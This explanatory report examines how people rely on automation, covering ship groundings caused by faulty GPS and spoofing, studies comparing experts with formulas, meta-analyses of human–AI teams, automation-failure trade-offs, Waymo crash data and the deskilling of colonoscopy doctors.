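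The crew felt strong vibrations, but the chart showed deep water, so they carried on and ran aground again 11 minutes later. The captain told the Swedish rescue centre that the ship had lost propulsion and was drifting. An operator there saw from tracking data that it seemed to be aground, but the captain replied that the chart showed 30 metres of water. He realised the chart was wrong only after the centre called again and asked him to check a paper chart, about an hour and a half after the second grounding. At least 49 cubic metres of heavy fuel oil leaked into the bay.

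The second GPS receiver worked throughout, and the crew could have connected it to the chart with a switch. The radar also showed land on both sides of the ship. The company has since installed receivers that switch over automatically.

In Australia, a pilot prevented a similar accident by looking out of the window. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024) describes how one of three GPS units on the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar began to give false positions in May 2022. The ship came within 200 metres of a reef that ships normally pass at about 1,500 metres. The pilot then noticed that a navigation light was showing red, which meant danger, and turned away. An electronic alert came only after he had seen the light.

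### How crews use the charts

Because accident reports leave out the voyages on which crews used electronic charts without trouble, British and Danish accident investigators interviewed 155 users and observed crews on 31 ships in 2018. *Collaborative study on the application and usability of ECDIS published*, a summary by the British agency MAIB, reports that users unanimously considered the continuous display of the ship's position a major contribution to safety. But the charts gave so many false alarms that most operators disabled or ignored the alerts.

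The full study, which the Danish agency DMAIB also published, explains why crews seldom check the satellite position. The position is usually right, so a manual check rarely finds a problem, and some officers consider checking counterproductive. Officers who had experienced bad chart data or false satellite positions understood much better why checks matter. The investigators also concluded that officers' paper-chart skills were fading, leaving them less able to take over if the electronic system failed. They based this on interviews and observation, and did not test officers' skills.

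Electronic charts probably still prevent more groundings than they cause. An officer who plots a position every hour on a ship travelling at 15 knots may not discover an error until the ship has gone another 15 miles, while an electronic chart updates the ship's position continuously. In 2007, the ship classification society DNV forecast that making the charts compulsory would cut groundings by about a third (PortNews, *Push for mandatory electronic charts continues*). *Worldwide and Routespecific Coverage of Electronic Navigational Charts* cites safety assessments of several types of ship that found the charts a cost-effective way to reduce risk. In *From Paper to Digital*, a survey of 154 seafarers, most respondents said the charts improved safety, though many worried about poor training and system crashes.

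These are forecasts and opinions, not counts of groundings before and after ships adopted the charts. A comparison of those counts would also have to account for improvements in radar, training and ship tracking over the same period. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though its direction is fairly clear.

### Jamming and false signals

The Royal Majesty and Marco Polo lost their positions by accident, but armed forces now disrupt satellite navigation deliberately, mainly to protect themselves against drones and missiles. Jamming drowns out the weak satellite signals with radio noise. Spoofing sends imitation signals that make the receiver calculate a false position. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, Ramsey Faragher, head of Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation, explains that the two often work together. The jamming makes a receiver lose the real satellites, and when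 it searches for them again, it finds the stronger false signals.

Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, reports that interference affected more than 1,100 commercial ships in and around the Gulf on 28 February 2026, the day American and Israeli forces began attacking Iran. The figure comes from Windward, a ship-tracking company. Lloyd's List Intelligence, another data firm, evidently counts differently. It recorded 1,735 incidents affecting 655 vessels by 3 March, most lasting three or four hours. Over a wider area, researchers at Georgia Tech studied 367,000 ships and found 22 spoofing hot spots, according to *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) by RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS.

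Some ships' systems placed them at airports or on Iranian land, which a crew could hardly miss. A false position a mile or two from the true one would look plausible, as the Royal Majesty's drifting position did, and so would be harder for crews to notice and for tracking companies to count.

On 10 May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah. According to Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*, its displayed position had jumped hundreds of miles south, which disoriented the crew, and salvage took more than five weeks. The day before the grounding, a British reporting centre had warned of interference in the area, the shipping news site gCaptain reported. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the shipping company has not confirmed the cause. Tracking companies, not accident investigators, made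 the link to spoofing. If they are right, the crew's main difficulty was probably working out where they were rather than spotting the error, since a jump of hundreds of miles is easy to notice.

Faragher counts two groundings and one collision caused by interference in 2025, which cost nearly $100 million in total. Interference disrupted thousands of voyages, so most crews evidently cope. On 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, lost GPS and reported it by radio, and all reached port safely. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, think the likely cause was a GPS test. Those crews faced missing signals, which are easier to recognise than false ones.

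Aircraft have the same problem, and incidents of GPS interference in aviation rose by about 500% between January and August 2024, according to The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*. Airliners also carry inertial sensors, which work out the aircraft's movement without outside signals, but their errors grow over time, as they do in dead reckoning. Pilots can correct these errors using radio beacons, though none of the 16 airline pilots in NASA's experiment still practised navigating by beacon alone.

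### Backup methods

A second satellite receiver would have saved the Marco Polo but offers little protection against spoofing, because the same false signals can reach both receivers. Using European, Russian or Chinese satellites as well as GPS helps if one system fails, but a jammer can cover their frequencies too.

Near a coast, radar is the most practical backup. An officer can plot the ship's position by measuring the distance and direction of a headland. Some electronic charts can also lay the radar image over the map, so that a false position shows up as a coastline in the wrong place. The Marco Polo's chart lacked this function. Officers in the British and Danish study valued the overlay highly, but some port inspectors did not accept it as a proper position check. The investigators saw a strong case for changing international rules so that inspectors would accept it.

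Radar is little help in the open ocean, where no land is within range. An officer there can use a sextant to measure the angles of several stars above the horizon and calculate the ship's position. Each angle places the ship on a line, and an error of a sixtieth of a degree shifts that line by one nautical mile. The method is immune to jamming, but it needs a clear sky and a visible horizon, so star sights are usually possible only around dawn and dusk. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015 after dropping it about a decade earlier.

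Radio systems on land can work in cloud and at night. In 2010 the United States switched off Loran-C, the system the Royal Majesty's officers neglected. Several countries have since worked on eLoran, a more accurate version whose signals are much stronger than those from satellites and therefore harder to jam. Another project, R-Mode, would add positioning signals to existing coastal radio stations. Researchers are also trying to calculate positions using signals from communications satellites and mobile phone masts.

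With an independent radio system, the ship's computers could continuously compare that system's position with the satellite position and warn the crew when the two differed. The NTSB called for such comparisons in 1997. The alarm would have to be rare and clear enough that crews did not silence it as they do other alarms.

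## Comparisons of people and machines across many tasks

The cases so far come from three industries, and several are famous because something went wrong. Researchers have also pooled hundreds of experiments on other tasks, beginning with comparisons of expert judgement with simple formulas.

### Experts against formulas

In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 prisoners released on parole in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age and number of earlier offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted who would succeed. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*,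 knew of no earlier comparison of this kind.

The psychologist Paul Meehl found about 20 studies comparing experts' predictions with a formula's for his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula did at least as well as the experts in every study, allowing for a statistical error in one. In one study, counsellors predicted new students' college grades after interviewing them and reading their personality tests and an eight-page form. The formula used only an aptitude score and school grades. It was about as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

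The pooled analysis that Kahneman and Klein cite covers 136 studies and 617 comparisons. Grove and Meehl counted one method as better only if the gap was large enough to matter, such as 60% of predictions correct against 50%. By that standard, formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in eight, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. In most of the studies, the experts had all the formula's information and more. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full account of the analysis, puts the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Experienced experts did no better against the formulas than beginners, and experts did relatively worse when they had interview notes.

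Grove and Meehl left out studies in which the experts could decline to judge the hardest cases but the formula had to judge them all. This makes the comparison fair, but it also leaves untested whether people can recognise cases the machine cannot handle, as pilots and ships' officers must. The included studies mostly concern predictions about people's health or behaviour, so they test judgement with several variables but seldom under time pressure or against an opponent who reacts.

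### Why a crude formula is good enough

Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that a formula can beat an expert even when its weights are badly chosen. The formulas he studied put each piece of information on a common scale, multiply it by a weight and add up the results. He compared several ways of choosing the weights. One used the weights that best reproduced the judges' past decisions. Another picked weights at random, except that a good sign always counted in a person's favour. A third gave everything equal weight.

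The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 would be perfect.

| Prediction | Judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient is neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
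| Later staff ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The formula that imitates the judges does better than they do because it applies their approach the same way every time. In an invented example, an admissions officer's usual way of weighing applications would produce scores that correlate 0.50 with later success. But mood, tiredness and the previous application also affect each score, so the officer's actual scores correlate only 0.70 with those the usual approach would give. If those influences are unrelated to the applicants' later success, the actual scores correlate only 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35 with it.

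Random and equal weights work because the exact weights matter little. Suppose that one formula counts test scores twice as heavily as grades and another does the reverse. The two formulas' results have a correlation of 0.80 if scores and grades are unrelated, and 0.93 if scores and grades have a correlation of 0.5. Fitted weights should be better in principle, but Dawes suggests that they need at least 15 to 20 past cases for each piece of information before they predict new cases better than equal weights do.

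People still have to decide which information matters. Dawes describes doctors who examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, noted several features of each and then rated how severe the disease was. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had noted did. Dawes and a colleague had written earlier that "the whole trick" is to know what to look at and then how to add. UPS's planners learned the importance of knowing what to look at when their program failed its early road tests because it took no account of things that drivers knew.

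Adding up factors also requires that an increase in any one of them always moves the result in the same direction. That is a fair assumption about school grades but not about aircraft, where raising the nose increases lift at first and reduces it once the wing stalls.

### People and AI working together

These studies compared formulas with people, but most of the automation in cockpits and taxis works alongside people. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together, so the researchers could test whether the combination did better than people alone (augmentation) and better than either one alone (synergy).

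They expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If scores on a test typically vary by about 10 points from the average, a *g* of −0.23 means the pair scored 2.3 points lower than the better of the two alone. A randomly chosen result from the pair would beat one from the better performer about 44% of the time.

| Comparison | Average *g* | Margin of error |
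|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, for creating something, such as a text or image | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

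On average, pairs therefore did better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the person and the AI did better alone. The last two rows, which matter more than the average, show that adding an AI helped when the person was the stronger of the two, but adding a person made results worse when the AI was stronger.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same screen layout and pool of participants for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time, and the pair managed 69%, less than the AI alone. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time, and the pair reached 90%, better than either alone. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. The researchers suggest, but did not directly test, that people who are good at a task can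 also tell when to trust the advice.

SESAR's simulations of collision avoidance fit the same pattern. Pilots cannot match TCAS at calculating closing speeds, and nearly all the benefit of automating the response came from more crews following its advice. Cao and colleagues found a synergy in forecasting share prices that did not depend on a person deciding when to defer to the machine.

Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its advice, made no significant difference on average. Splitting the work might help more, but only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average *g* was 0.22, with a margin of error from −0.42 to 0.87. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* quotes Malone's advice that people and AI should each do what they do better than the other, but with so few experiments, this is still mostly untested.

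The results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular task. Many of the participants were students or online workers, and the AI systems are now old. Decisions between fixed options made up about 85% of the results, and creative tasks about 10%. Today's systems are far stronger, so AI alone will more often outperform a person alone. If the pattern still holds, having a person make the final decision will more often reduce accuracy. But people now use AI in more varied ways than accepting or rejecting a single suggestion, so the old results may not apply.

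### What practice and feedback might change

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They reviewed all 74 papers behind the analysis. In a typical experiment, participants had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included a condition in which participants learned the outcome.

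When people received feedback, the average *g* for the person and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone, was 0.12. Without feedback it was −0.17. Both margins of error include zero, and the researchers call the evidence for a difference tentative. The difference was larger when the AI explained its advice, with a *g* of −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. People who read a plausible explanation and never learn whether the advice was right may trust it more.

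The figure of 0.30 is based on only 24 results, and its margin of error runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the experiments that provided feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues adjusted for each factor in the original analysis, one at a time, and the result always pointed in the same direction, but they want experiments that vary feedback directly.

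Their argument is consistent with Kahneman and Klein's condition that expertise needs quick and clear feedback. It also suggests that the experiments are a poor guide to taxi drivers who use a program for months and soon learn whether each suggestion led to a passenger. The experiments may be a better guide to pilots, who get a resolution advisory every few years and seldom learn what would have happened without it.

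### How far the cost of automation failures extends

These experiments compare average accuracy, so they don't isolate what happens when an automated system breaks down. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Nine of them tested how people coped when the automation broke down and they had to take over.

They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means every step up in automation improved performance, and −1 means every step made it worse. The average score was 0.51 for performance in routine operation and −0.34 for performance when the automation failed. According to Wickens and colleagues, more automation also reduced people's workload and weakened their awareness of what the system was doing.

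The trade-off looked steepest when automation went from analysing information to recommending or choosing actions. Across the six experiments that crossed this line, the score for failure performance was −0.90. But only two of them measured failure performance, and both came from the same research group, so the result is a plausible warning to designers but a weak basis for a general rule.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance when the automation failed, and it found no effect of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning accept the trade-off for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but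 not for complex work.

Jamieson and Skraaning's own evidence comes mainly from simulated nuclear control rooms. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they reanalysed four studies. In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power while crews dealt with faults. The researchers identified 17 moments when the crews had probably lost track of the plant, but experts who examined these moments did not find the expected decline in performance.

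Two experiments in 2002 varied how much of the operators' written procedures a computer carried out. In the first, automation made routine work more efficient and did not affect how well participants handled failures. But the participants worked alone, and most were engineers rather than licensed operators. In the second, licensed crews tested a similar system. More automation did not worsen their handling of failures, and Jamieson and Skraaning found that the crews' awareness of the situation improved.

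Wickens and colleagues reply that the second experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant stuck open, but the computer guiding the crew kept working. Automation that helps people diagnose a plant fault would not be expected to make them worse at diagnosing it. The accidents on flight 447 and the Royal Majesty, by contrast, began when the automation itself lost its data. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance, and its awareness test covered which readings were important but not what those readings were. Operators also reported more difficulty with the procedures at higher degrees of automation, which is consistent with the trade-off.

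These are strong objections to the experiment as a test of the trade-off, but evidence about professionals is still missing. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces. It may also be hard to settle, because real systems can seldom be ranked neatly by degree of automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to rank nuclear scenarios from a 1998 study this way, they could justify almost any order. Several airlines had a similar difficulty, since pilots combine the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle in different ways. The airlines gave up rigid levels and let pilots choose a suitable combination.

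### Driverless cars and colonoscopies

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analysed more than 270 million miles they drove without a driver up to June 2026. According to Fortune, it found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

The company did the analysis itself, and the result depends on how well it matched the human drivers to the places where its cars operate. The mileage is also better evidence about injuries than about deaths. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so at that rate we would expect only about three deaths over the whole distance.

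On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway trips across the country while continuing on city streets. The cars face all four kinds of complexity, and these incidents involved novelty. A human driver would probably have understood what the patrol cars were doing, but the injury figures leave out these incidents because they caused no injuries.

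A 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined how experts' own skills change after they start using AI. It followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using a program that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, and it counted only examinations done without the program. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the program was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 1.6 to 10.5.

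This is the before-and-after comparison that NASA's experiment on Boeing 747 pilots lacked, and the loss appeared within about three months. But the doctors may have been more rushed in the later period, when they carried out 1,382 examinations, including those with AI, against 795 in the earlier one. Even with the program switched on, they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower rate than before it was introduced. Since randomised trials have generally found that such programs increase detection, a heavier workload or a different mix of patients probably explains part of the drop.
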